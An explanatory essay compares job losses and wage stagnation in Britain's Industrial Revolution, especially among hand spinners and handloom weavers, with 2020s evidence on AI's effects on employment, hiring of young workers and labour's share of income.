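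National registration of deaths began only in 1837, so the urban figure for the 1820s is based on a few places with good burial records, and some historians doubt that the towns became deadlier. Average life expectancy nationally could have stalled even if they didn't. Suppose people live to 42 on average in the countryside and 30 in the towns. If the share of people living in towns rises from 10% to 30%, the national average falls from 40.8 to 38.4, even though nowhere has become less healthy.

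Town workers earned more, but probably not enough to make up for the risk. Clark found that wages were up to 25% higher in towns, but that higher living costs, especially rent, offset most of the difference.

Adult height is a rough record of how well people ate and how often they were ill as children. In the records of women convicts transported to Australia, Stephen Nicholas and Deborah Oxley found that Englishwomen born in the countryside in 1815 were about three-quarters of an inch shorter than those born in 1800. The much larger army records are harder to interpret. Roderick Floud and his colleagues read them as showing that average height rose among men born up to about the 1820s and then fell for a generation. Others find a fall that began in the 18th century.

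The army turned away short men, so researchers using its height records have to estimate how many are missing. Soldiers were also volunteers, so when civilian jobs improved, taller and healthier men may have stayed out of the army, making the average recruit shorter even if the population wasn't getting shorter. Howard Bodenhorn, Timothy Guinnane and Thomas Mroz argued in 2017 that this could account for much of the apparent decline in height.

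Jane Humphries studied more than 600 autobiographies by working-class men and found that the typical age at which they started work fell to about ten during the Industrial Revolution. She links this partly to fathers whose pay was too low or unreliable to support a family. Her sample is not random, because it excludes women and men who never learned to write well enough to tell their stories. The 1851 census recorded an occupation for about 37% of boys and 20% of girls aged ten to fourteen, but it probably missed many children who helped their parents at home.

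In 1998 Feinstein adjusted his wage series for unemployment, the number of dependants in each family and the costs of living in towns. He concluded that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s.

Wage series also leave out some of the gains, because they track manual workers and not people who left manual work. In Allen's social tables, the lower middle class grew from 8.6% of families in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846. But average wages obscure the losses of handloom weavers, whose weekly pay fell by nearly three-quarters between 1805 and 1830.

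### The pause as a guide to AI

In August 2025 James Pethokoukis, a columnist who is usually optimistic about technology, warned in the *Washington Post* that AI could bring another Engels' pause, and that politicians would be less willing to wait for it to end this time. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, replied that December with *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, which denies that workers had to wait fifty years for higher wages. It points to a stable labour share, war debts, bad harvests and slow productivity growth.

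ITIF is probably right about the labour share, and its productivity figures agree with Crafts's. But slow productivity growth would help explain stagnant wages, so it isn't evidence that wages didn't stagnate. ITIF also quotes a study that found large gains for workers after 1820, but that is fifty years after Arkwright's and Watt's patents, so the study does little to show that workers benefited quickly. ITIF also argues that a phrase it treats as Engels's deserves suspicion because of what Engels's followers did, but the phrase is Allen's, and he bases his case on wage and output data.

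In her June 2026 Financial Times column, *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?*, Sarah O'Connor thinks both sides are wrong to look to that period for evidence about wages today. She argues that the data are patchy and unreliable, and that early industrial Britain had no universal suffrage, legal trade unions or modern welfare state. She sees little reason to expect wages to behave the same way under such different institutions.

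The range of estimates for 1780 to 1840, from 12% to 46.5%, supports her point about the data. But even Clark's 46.5% is only about 0.6% a year, which is slow by modern standards. Her point about institutions is stronger, and population growth adds to it. If wages stagnated mainly because a fast-growing population had to live off limited land, Britain's experience is a poor guide to rich countries today, where most people work far from the land and populations grow slowly.

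Allen's mechanism could recur more easily because it doesn't depend on scarce land or expensive food. It requires a technology that needs a lot of new capital, as AI does, and few good ways to use less of it. But Crafts warns that anyone who wants a historical example of rapid labour-saving progress that badly hurt labour's share "must look elsewhere". We therefore can't infer from the British record whether labour's share will fall under AI.

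O'Connor also complains that averages miss how work itself changed. When Anthropic interviewed 80,000 Claude users in 159 countries, people worried about jobs and the economy, but also about their autonomy and about losing the ability to think for themselves. O'Connor recommends novels of the period, such as Elizabeth Gaskell's *North and South*, for a sense of what living through such a change was like, though they are a poor guide to how many people lost their work.

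## How many people did the textile machines put out of work?

Around 1770, about 700,000 people in Britain, nearly all of them women, earned money by spinning yarn by hand. By the 1830s, machines had taken over almost all of that work. The handloom weavers, who are much better known, numbered about 240,000 at their peak. Britain had no unemployment statistics, so nobody can say how many spinners or weavers were left with no work at all, and historians still disagree about whether the result was mass unemployment.

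### The spinners

Hand spinners twisted wool, flax or cotton into yarn on a wheel, usually at home. Dealers supplied the fibre and paid by the amount spun. In *Stranded spinsters* (2018), the economic historians Humphries and Schneider explain that women often stopped spinning at harvest time and spun more in winter, when there was little farm work. The pay was low, but dealers sent fibre to villages all over the country, so a farm labourer's wife could earn something even if she lived far from a textile town.

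Benjamin Schneider's *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, published in *Past & Present* in 2026, is a much fuller study of these women. It draws on more than 200 written sources, such as travellers' reports and parish surveys. Schneider writes that spinning employed about 8% of the British population in 1770, probably more than any other work outside farming. The historian Craig Muldrew had put the figure for England at perhaps 10%. Humphries and Schneider had earlier divided the amount of fibre Britain used by the amount one person could spin, which gave more than 500,000 full-time spinners in 1750. Many women spun only part of the time, so the number of people who did some spinning must have been higher.

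Output per spinner rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830. By the 1851 census, less than 1% of the population worked in factory jobs that the new machines had directly created, and men and boys held more than half of these jobs. Britain had about 21 million people by then, so women and girls held at most about 100,000 of these jobs, or one for every seven hand spinners of 1770. In Schneider's terms, about 7.5% of the population would have needed to find other work.

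The new jobs were also in the wrong places, at first often in remote valleys and later in northern towns. Mill work paid about twice as much as hand spinning in the 1790s, but a married woman in Suffolk could not take it without moving her family to a place with few jobs for her husband. Many early mill owners had so much trouble finding workers that they took orphans from the parish authorities.

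### What the parish surveys can show

Schneider relied most on three surveys. The agricultural writer Arthur Young toured England around 1770 and found work for women almost everywhere, with spinning in more than half of the places he described. Frederick Eden, who surveyed the poor in 1797, still found only a few places where women's work was scarce or seasonal. In 1834 a royal commission on the Poor Law, the system of parish relief, published replies from 1,563 parishes. Of these, 34% reported little or irregular work for women and another 14% reported none. Work was seasonal in 19%, including some of the 34%.

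Schneider checked whether the 1834 parishes had always been short of work by comparing places that appear in both Young's books and the 1834 replies. Around 1770, only one of these places had little or irregular work for women, and more than 40% had spinning. By 1834, none reported spinning, half had little or irregular work for women, and in more than a fifth the work was seasonal.

These are percentages of parishes, not of women, so a hamlet counts as much as a town. The 1,563 parishes that chose to reply were only about a tenth of those in England and Wales. The local officials and clergymen who answered may have had their own ideas about what counted as work for a woman. Arable farms also needed fewer women in these years, so the end of spinning was not the only cause. But several parishes mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked about it. The journalist William Cobbett made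 the same complaint in the 1820s about a Cotswold village that had once spun wool for the blanket makers of Witney.

The surveys also don't track individuals. Most of the women who were spinning in 1770 had died by 1834, so the 700,000 is a count of lost jobs, not dismissed workers. Some women lost their income in mid-life, and many others grew up in villages where their mothers' work no longer existed. Eden's survey suggests that the worst losses came after 1797, which makes sense because machines took over cotton before wool and flax.

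Historians long paid little attention to the loss of spinning work. *The Past and Future of Work* (Schneider and Vipond, 2023) traces this neglect to J. H. Clapham, who claimed in 1926, without evidence, that other rural work had replaced spinning and that only some widows and other women who lived by it had suffered badly. Later historians debating living standards looked mainly at men's unemployment. Women tended to combine several kinds of work and so left fewer records, and few economic historians thought to turn written descriptions into numbers. Hundreds of parishes reported too little work for women, which is hard to reconcile with some historians' belief that women left paid work because they preferred housework or leisure.

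The loss may have had long-lasting effects. Humphries and Schneider think it helped to create the male-breadwinner family, at a time when few labourers earned enough to support a family alone. Many such families had to ask the parish for help. According to Schneider, women's paid employment did not return to its pre-industrial level until the 1980s.

### Why weavers prospered first

Cloth needs both yarn and weaving, so a machine that makes yarn cheaper creates work for weavers. Suppose a piece of cloth costs 20 shillings, 14 for the yarn and 6 for the weaving. If the yarn falls to 4 shillings, the cloth costs 10. If people then buy three times as much cloth, merchants need three times as much weaving.

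The real cost of yarn fell even further. According to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024), spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours by hand in the early 18th century, 2,000 hours on the first spinning mules around 1780, and 300 by about 1795. The number of people weaving cotton on handlooms rose from 108,000 in 1788 to 240,000 in 1820. In 1768 a weaver had earned about the same as a building labourer, according to *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2016). But for some years demand grew faster than the number of weavers, and they were very well paid. In the best years before 1800, they are said to have earned 40 shillings for a four-day week.

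Allen argues that these high earnings helped to bring about the power loom. William Horrocks patented the first commercially successful one in 1803. It passed the thread across the cloth about 35 times a minute, allowing for stoppages, compared with 65 for a good hand weaver. Mill owners could make up for the slow speed by running it for 12 to 14 hours a day and hiring women, who earned less than hand weavers. Another new machine prepared the yarn, so one weaver and an assistant could mind two looms.

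Allen then calculated that if hand weavers had earned only a labourer's wage, a piece of standard cloth would have sold for 249 pence instead of 279. At that price, a power loom would have needed a speed of about 64 to be worth buying, nearly twice the speed of Horrocks's loom, and Allen doubts that anyone would have paid for the extra years of development. Ulster provides some support for this. Manufacturers there could have woven linen on slightly altered cotton looms by the 1840s, but labour was so cheap that they kept using handlooms until wages rose after the Famine.

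### The fall of the handloom weavers

Acemoglu and Johnson collect these figures for the cotton industry. Earnings are in old pence, with 240 to the pound.

| Year | Hand weavers | Power looms | Hand weaver's weekly earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | hardly any | 240d |
| 1813 | 212,000 | 2,400 | – |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 99d |
| 1830–34 | 200,000–250,000 | at least 100,000 | 75d (1830) |

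Hand weavers earned about twice as much as cotton factory workers in 1806 and about a fifth less in 1820. Food prices did not fall nearly enough to make up for this. A parliamentary committee of 1835 calculated how many pounds of flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver's weekly income could buy. The average of the four fell from 281 pounds in 1797 to 1804 to 103 pounds in 1818 to 1825. The committee was responding to weavers' petitions, so its witnesses had a reason to exaggerate, but sources with no sympathy for the weavers describe the same collapse. Weekly earnings may understate the collapse, because by the 1830s many weavers seem to have been working 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week.

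The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026) attributes the 59% fall in hand weavers' earnings between 1800 and 1820 to the power loom. But there seem to have been too few power looms by 1820 to have caused most of that fall. On Allen's figures, a power loom of about 1820 was roughly as fast as a good hand weaver, and a mill could run it for perhaps 72 hours a week, compared with 47.5 hours of hand weaving. The 14,150 power looms could therefore do the work of about 21,000 good hand weavers, or 9% of the number at work. Tens of thousands of newcomers had also taken up weaving in the good years, because it was easy to learn and a loom was cheap, and peace in 1815 brought soldiers home to look for work.

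The power loom mattered much more after 1820. By 1833 there were seven times as many power looms as in 1820, and they were perhaps a third faster. They could do the work of about 200,000 hand weavers, nearly the whole trade, which ruled out any recovery in hand weaving.

The weavers stayed in their trade for a surprisingly long time. They outnumbered cotton factory workers until 1833, and the statistician G. H. Wood estimated that about 43,000 were left in 1850 and about 3,000 in 1862. Many hated the idea of factory discipline, which would have taken away their freedom to choose their own hours and work alongside their families. But most had no better work to go to anyway. Weaving mills employed only about 11,000 people in 1820, many of them women and children, and Lancashire had no other booming industry. The weavers' main problem was therefore very low pay, and a count of people with no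 work would have missed most of them.

### Ricardo changes his mind

David Ricardo, the leading British economist of the time, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter, "On Machinery", to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He wrote that his opinion had changed considerably, and that he now thought machines could make workers worse off while the machines' owner lost nothing.

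In Ricardo's example, a capitalist has £20,000. Of this, £7,000 is in buildings and equipment, and £13,000 is in food and other necessities, which he uses to pay his workers.

1. In a normal year, the workers produce necessaries worth £15,000. He consumes £2,000 as his profit and has £13,000 left to pay them again.
2. One year he has half of them build a machine instead. They finish the year with a machine worth £7,500 and only £7,500 of necessaries.
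3. He takes his usual £2,000. His capital is still £20,000 (7,000 + 7,500 + 5,500), but only £5,500 of it can pay workers.

The capitalist in Ricardo's example is as rich as before, but he can afford 58% less labour. The example assumes that this year's wages come out of last year's stock of goods, which few economists would accept now. The workers in it also lose out because the capitalist spent their wages on building a machine, which isn't quite what happened to the weavers. Senior, in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), accepted Ricardo's case but thought machinery could lower general wages in only one other case, where the machine used up more of the goods workers needed than it produced. A horse does this if it eats the crop of land that could have fed a family. Ricardo expected higher productivity to lead to more saving and more demand for labour in the long run.

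Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably changed Ricardo's mind. He had rejected a similar argument from the economist John Barton in 1817, but he entered Parliament in 1819 and sat on its committee on the Poor Laws while weavers were protesting. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial, since nobody has found a passage where Ricardo says the weavers were his reason.

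### When machines raise wages

In Acemoglu and Johnson's own theory, automation can raise average productivity while reducing the demand for workers, even without Ricardo's assumption about the stock of goods. An employer decides whether to hire based on what one more worker would add, which can be very different from what the average worker produces. In a fully automatic mill with one attendant, output per worker is very high, but a second attendant would add almost nothing.

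In theory, new machines affect the demand for labour in three ways. They reduce it by taking over tasks that people used to do, which Acemoglu and Johnson call displacement. They increase it by lowering costs, because customers buy more and firms then need more people for the tasks that machines can't do, in the same industry or in others. They can also create new tasks for people, such as repairing locomotives or keeping a railway's accounts. Acemoglu and Johnson think this raises wages most reliably.

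If everyone still has work, the average real wage is output per worker multiplied by labour's share, so automation's effect on wages depends on which of the two changes more. Suppose automation raises output per worker by 10% but cuts labour's share from 60% to 50%. Wages then fall by about 8%, because 1.10 × 50/60 = 0.92. They would rise only if output per worker grew by more than 20%. If new tasks bring labour's share back up to 55%, the same 10% gain raises wages by a little under 1%. The machines most likely to lower wages are therefore those just good enough to replace people, since they save their owners little money. Horrocks's loom, which barely covered its costs, was one of these.

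Spinning machines raised weavers' wages because weaving still needed people. When power looms made cloth cheaper, customers again bought more of it, but machines did the extra weaving and most of the extra spinning. Clothing was a small part of most families' spending, so cheaper cloth left them little extra to spend on other things. New tasks were rare before the railways and became common only after about 1850.

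Acemoglu and Johnson add that workers need enough power to claim a share of the gains. Fewer than 10% of British men could vote before 1832, and workers could not legally bargain together for much of this period. This lack of power may help explain why factory workers' real wages hardly rose between 1820 and 1850 while their employers prospered. It probably explains less about the hand weavers, because even a strong union would have struggled to protect their pay when machines did the same work more cheaply.

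Their account of the spinners is less convincing. They argue that mechanization was fairly painless for spinners because the growth of weaving soon absorbed those it displaced. But the number of hand weavers rose by only 132,000 between 1788 and 1820, less than a fifth of the number of hand spinners in 1770. Much of the new weaving was also in Lancashire, while spinning work had been lost all over the country.

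### Was it mass unemployment?

The best-known sceptic is Joel Mokyr, an economic historian and Nobel laureate. *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015) accepts that mechanisation caused great distress but argues that it did not cause large-scale unemployment. Workers' leaders complained about long hours in the mills, which suggests that too little work was not the main problem. Even machine-breakers often had other grievances, such as low wages. The weavers' ordeal was "by and large a one-generation affair", and their children could become engineers or telegraph operators. Economists of the time did not foresee such jobs because they expected machines to make old products more cheaply and overlooked new products. In a shorter article for the LSE, Mokyr and his co-authors found "scant evidence of widespread, long-term idle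 labour" but thought the pessimists had a stronger case on wages.

Schneider replies that the evidence was scant because nobody had gathered it. The complaints about long hours came from the factory districts, but many of the parishes without work for women were elsewhere. A woman who had farm work in August but none in January is also easy to miss if one looks only for people with no work at all. His findings make it hard to argue that everyone who lost work quickly found new work.

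But they don't show that the whole economy ran short of jobs. Acemoglu and Johnson, who are far gloomier than Mokyr about this period, also find no mass unemployment, because output and employment were growing across many industries. Both sides could be right if men found work in those industries while women in farming villages did not. "One generation" is also less reassuring than it sounds, because someone who took up weaving at fifteen in 1805 would have been forty in 1830, after 25 years of falling pay.

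Schneider calls hand spinning atypical because it employed so many people and its productivity rose so much. Most new technologies have disrupted far fewer lives, although he and Jonathan Jayes have found other cases that led to long-term unemployment. In America, the automation of telephone exchanges in the early 20th century pushed operators into worse-paid jobs or out of work.

When British bootmaking mechanised in the second half of the 19th century, the change did much less harm to the people already in the trade. Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026) reports a study by the economic historian Hillary Vipond, who used more than 170 million census records from 1851 to 1911. She found that 152,000 craft jobs disappeared and 144,000 new ones appeared. Machines spread slowly and people kept buying boots, so few bootmakers had to leave, but young men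 stopped entering the craft.

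## How much has work changed in the 2020s?

American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, four years after the release of ChatGPT. The mix of jobs has changed faster since the pandemic than it did in the 2010s, but much of that change began before ChatGPT. The clearest sign of an effect from AI is that employers have cut back on hiring people in their early twenties for the kinds of work AI does best. Most people already doing that work have kept their jobs. Victorian bootmaking also took on fewer newcomers while most of its existing workers stayed.

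### Occupational churn since 1880

The formula for occupational churn, the change in the mix of jobs between two dates, is:

churn = ½ × Σ |share of jobs at the end − share of jobs at the start|

The sum covers every occupation, and the vertical bars mean that a fall counts the same as a rise. Suppose an economy has only three occupations. Over ten years, farmers fall from 50% to 40% of jobs, factory workers rise from 30% to 33%, and clerks rise from 20% to 27%. The changes of 10, 3 and 7 points add up to 20, and half of that gives a churn of 10%. The formula halves the sum because each move is counted twice, once as a loss to farming and once as a gain in another occupation.

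Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, measured churn in American jobs back to 1880 by tracking shifts in employment among 20 broad groups of jobs. Churn was highest from 1940 to 1970, when farming's share of jobs fell by more than 13 percentage points and transport's fell from 15% to 8% as cars replaced railways. It was lowest from 1990 to 2017, the years of the web and the smartphone. ITIF's *False Alarmism* (2017), using data back to 1850, had also found churn at a historic low.

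By the same formula, work changed more slowly in England and Wales during the Industrial Revolution than it later did in America. The Cambridge figures for men in farming, manufacturing, services and mining give churn in England and Wales of about 1.4 points a decade between 1710 and 1817, and about 3 points a decade between 1817 and 1871. In America, the decline of farming alone produced about 4 points a decade from 1880 to 1970.

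That reflects the measure as much as it reflects Lancashire. The British occupational groups are so broad that a move from the handloom to the mill adds nothing to churn, and they leave out women, so they miss the hand spinners. Even with perfect records, churn would understate a loss like theirs, because it compares the jobs people have, and someone who loses her work and finds no other drops out of the calculation. Deming and colleagues also note that leaving an American farm usually meant moving to a town, which churn does not record.

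### The jump after the pandemic

Churn in the United States was lower from 2010 to 2019 than in almost any decade since the 1880s. When Deming and colleagues extended the period to 2022, churn was higher than in any period since the 1970s, and it was slightly higher still when they extended the period to 2024.

Part of this jump comes from comparing periods of different lengths. The first lasts nine years and the last fourteen, so if jobs had kept shifting in the same direction at the same pace, the longer period would show over 50% more churn. Much of the rest has little to do with chatbots. Shops employed 850,000 fewer sales workers in 2023 than in 2013, while the number of people who stock shelves and fill orders rose from 1.8 million to more than 2.8 million, many of them in online retailers' warehouses. Science, technology and engineering jobs grew from 6.5% of employment in 2010 to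 nearly 10% in 2024. Restaurants and hairdressers lost many workers in 2020 and had regained only some of them by 2024. Deming and colleagues think an older kind of AI, which recommends products and manages stock, helped online shops outcompete physical ones. But in 2024 they thought it was too early to see any effect from ChatGPT.

The Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale University, tracks how the mix of jobs has changed since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and compares this with the change over similar periods after computers and the internet arrived. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, which covers the first 33 months, reports that the mix had changed only marginally faster than in the two earlier periods, and that the faster change had started before ChatGPT's release. The share of workers in highly exposed jobs (those with the most tasks that ChatGPT could speed up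 considerably) had stayed steady, and people from these jobs were not becoming more common among the unemployed.

The Budget Lab's latest analysis, from 14 October 2026, also finds no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Because AI reached workplaces at least as fast as computers did, this is good evidence against large job losses so far, but weaker evidence against smaller ones. The researchers compare their method to a detector that would notice a burning house but might miss a small fire on the stove.

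### The young workers whom employers did not hire

The best evidence of a small change in work comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. They used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how well a language model could do their tasks.

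Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. In July 2025, this gap was 15%.

Nothing comparable happened to older workers. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. Total employment at these firms rose by 6%, and by 4% in the most exposed group. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so a 19% gap in their exposed jobs amounts to little more than 1% of all jobs, which would barely change a measure like churn.

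The gap comes from hiring, since the rate at which young people leave or lose exposed jobs has fallen at least as much as it has for other young workers. Employers have also not adjusted base pay, but young people can still lose income if they cannot get hired in their trade. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, finds that new graduates from the most exposed subjects start out with employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower, partly because more of them go into lower-paying sectors.

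How people use AI seems to matter too. Anthropic classifies conversations with its model Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with Claude's help. Brynjolfsson and colleagues matched these conversations to occupations. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell most in occupations where people handed tasks over. It was flat or rising in those where people mostly used Claude as an aid. For workers over 40, that kind of use was associated with faster job growth.

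*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a broader count, covering white-collar workers of all ages, by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and a group called RAISE US. America has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, about 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million it would have if the trend of 2005 to 2019 had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Here too, the researchers attribute the gap to employers hiring fewer people rather than to layoffs.

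The estimate of 1.5 million missing jobs assumes that white-collar employment would have kept growing at its pre-2019 rate. The shortfall is about 4.5% of the expected total, so it would disappear if expected growth after 2019 were just 0.7 percentage points a year lower. The fall of 700,000 is more reliable because it doesn't depend on a projected trend.

### Interest rates and the pandemic

Both studies start measuring at a time when rising interest rates could also have reduced hiring. The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and took them from near zero to above 5% by the summer of 2023. High rates make it expensive to hire people for projects that will pay off only years later, as software companies often do.

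Companies had also hired heavily in 2021 and early 2022. For example, a firm that had 100 programmers in 2019 and grew by its normal 3% a year would have 119 by 2025. If it instead grew to 130 during the pandemic boom and then shrank back to 119, its staff would have fallen by 8% from the peak without AI replacing anyone. It would shrink mostly by not hiring, so the youngest applicants would suffer most.

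Iscenko and Millet (2026) called blaming AI a flawed diagnosis, and their data show that jobs more and less exposed to AI were already diverging before ChatGPT. SIEPR, a policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young exposed workers in America and Britain, but dates the start of those effects to 2022, when hardly any employer could have replaced a junior employee with a chatbot.

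Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that some divergence began earlier, and tested several rival explanations. The table gives their estimates of how much employment of 22- to 25-year-olds changed in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth. Each adjustment compares occupations that are similar on the factor listed.

| Adjustment | Difference by June 2026 |
|---|---|
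| None | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Working from home | −15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points |

Adjusting for interest rates makes no difference to the gap, which kept widening long after rates had peaked. The gap also remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computing jobs. Exposed jobs had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later fall took them below it.

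Education is the harder problem. Adjusting for it halves the estimate, and the −8 in the last row is too imprecise to rule out zero. Something other than AI may be hurting young graduates. Russell Sage Foundation's *The Changing College-to-Work Transition and The Rise of Precarious Graduates* points out that the number of graduates has been growing faster than the number of highly skilled jobs. But AI is best at the sort of work that graduates do, so adjusting for education may also remove some of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which is evidence that the problem isn't limited to graduates.

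AI therefore probably explains some, but not all, of the 19% gap. The ADP firms are larger than average and have more jobs exposed to AI, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators and don't claim to have measured an effect of AI.

### France, Canada and the call centres

French data show much the same pattern. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada, however, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026). Young people were also getting fewer jobs in occupations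 with little exposure to AI, which suggests a general slowdown.

Neither country provides a clean test of AI's effects, because central banks in Canada and the euro area also raised interest rates in 2022, at about the time AI arrived.

Call centres are a better place to look for a direct effect, because answering customers' questions is what chatbots do. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs estimates in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries at about the time AI chatbots spread. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the workers who leave call centres find other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Those jobs are also fairly exposed to AI, so some of these workers may have to change jobs again.

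Still, a fall of 5.3% in under three years is slow for work that looks so easy to automate. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026) reports that contact centres and business service firms in the Philippines added about 60,000 workers in 2025, by their own industry association's count. This can be consistent with Revelio's figure, because companies may be moving the remaining calls to cheaper countries while the total shrinks, and the Philippine figure also covers other office services.

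### Layoffs, unemployment and the share of pay

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that American companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Fortune, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers normally lay off well over a million people a month. The count could be too high, since a company with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that it is automating. It could also be too low, because some companies will not want to mention AI and because it excludes jobs that employers left unfilled.

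Goldman also estimates that construction linked to data centres employs 319,000 more people than its trend would predict. On these numbers, the AI boom has so far created more jobs than companies say AI has destroyed. But the new jobs are for different people. Goldman sees AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry, and a graphic designer can't easily become an electrician. The Suffolk spinners had a similar problem, because the new mill jobs were in Lancashire.

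Low unemployment does not settle the matter either. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) describes a labour market where hiring has stalled. If companies neither hire nor fire, unemployment can stay low because people with jobs are fairly safe, even while others struggle to find work. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a café also counts as employed. Even so, the Russell Sage Foundation puts unemployment among recent graduates above 5% and above the rate for the whole workforce, which had not happened in over three decades.

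The US labour share has reached a record low. In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income from a country's production. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the first year that the share has been below half since records began in 1929.

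This resembles what Allen described for early industrial Britain, but the 49.6% figure is not comparable with his figures or Crafts's. The American measure leaves out what self-employed people earn from their own work, and it counts as income the money that companies set aside to replace worn-out equipment. Chips go out of date quickly, so a boom in data centres can lower labour's share for a while without making the owners of capital any richer. The share had also been drifting down for decades before ChatGPT. The new low is consistent with AI shifting income from workers to owners, but it is hard to tell from this series alone.

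### The hand spinners at today's scale

Schneider compared the hand-spinning jobs lost with the factory jobs that replaced them, and estimated that about 7.5% of the British population would have needed other work. The same share of today's American population is about 26 million people. The table compares this with the losses so far and with one forecast, from the consultancy McKinsey's *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026). That paper estimates how many workers in declining occupations may need to change jobs over the next decade.

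| | Number | As a share of 26 million |
|---|---|---|
| Layoffs that companies attributed to AI | 208,000 | 0.8% |
| White-collar jobs missing from the trend | 1.5 million | 6% |
| Workers who may need new jobs within ten years | 11 million (6–16 million) | 42% (23–62%) |

Even if AI were responsible for every missing white-collar job, the loss so far would be about a seventeenth as large as the spinners'. The loss McKinsey forecasts would be much closer in size. McKinsey thinks the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces, so its forecast doesn't mean that 11 million people would be out of work. But Ramírez and colleagues expect that only about one in seven of these workers could move to other jobs with little or no retraining.

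The totals cover different lengths of time. Hand spinning took decades to disappear. Most of the loss seems to have come between Eden's survey in 1797 and the Poor Law replies of 1834, and 26 million people over 37 years is about 700,000 a year. Over the whole period from 1770, the average would be closer to 400,000. The 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs, if they all went missing after April 2023, also come to a little over 400,000 a year. So on the most pessimistic reading of the evidence, white-collar work in America could already be shrinking relative to its trend at roughly the pace of hand spinning. That reading assumes that AI caused the whole gap, which the research behind the figure does not, and the spinners' losses continued for two generations.

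Spinning is also an imperfect match because much of it was part-time work. Humphries and Schneider estimate that there were over 500,000 full-time spinners in 1750, while 700,000 people earned money from spinning around 1770. On those figures, the equivalent in full-time jobs today might be nearer 19 million than 26 million. Spinning also paid little, so each lost job took less out of national income than a lost office job does now.

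Losing work may have hurt families more during the Industrial Revolution than it does now. A labourer's household in 1800 needed the money it earned from spinning for food, and without it could turn only to parish relief. An American analyst who loses her job can claim unemployment insurance for some months, lives in a far richer country, and is more likely to have other employers nearby than a woman in a farming village was.

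### What AI can do and what employers use it for

Employment figures in 2026 mostly reflect what employers thought of the AI of 2024 and 2025. AI has improved a great deal since. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counts how often the result is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which are cheaper or slightly older models.

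An AI with a success rate of 41.3% can still save a client money, because the client can try it first and hire a person if it fails. Suppose a freelancer charges $600 for a project, and running the AI and checking its work costs $80. At a success rate of 2.5%, trying the AI first costs $80 plus 97.5% of $600, or $665 on average, which is more than hiring the freelancer directly. At 41.3%, the average cost is $432. Trying the AI first saves money once the success rate passes about 13%, so a modest improvement near that point can change the client's decision, just as a modest change in the speed of Horrocks's loom or in weavers' pay could decide whether a mill owner bought one.

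The best agents seem to have passed that point within thirteen months, at least for projects like these. The ADP data end in June 2026, and an employer who planned that year's hiring the previous autumn would have had no reason to expect this progress. If the new agents reduce demand for workers, the effect should appear in figures for 2027 or later. The example assumes that clients can recognise bad work cheaply, which they often can't. Freelance projects also have a clear brief and a finished product, unlike most salaried jobs.

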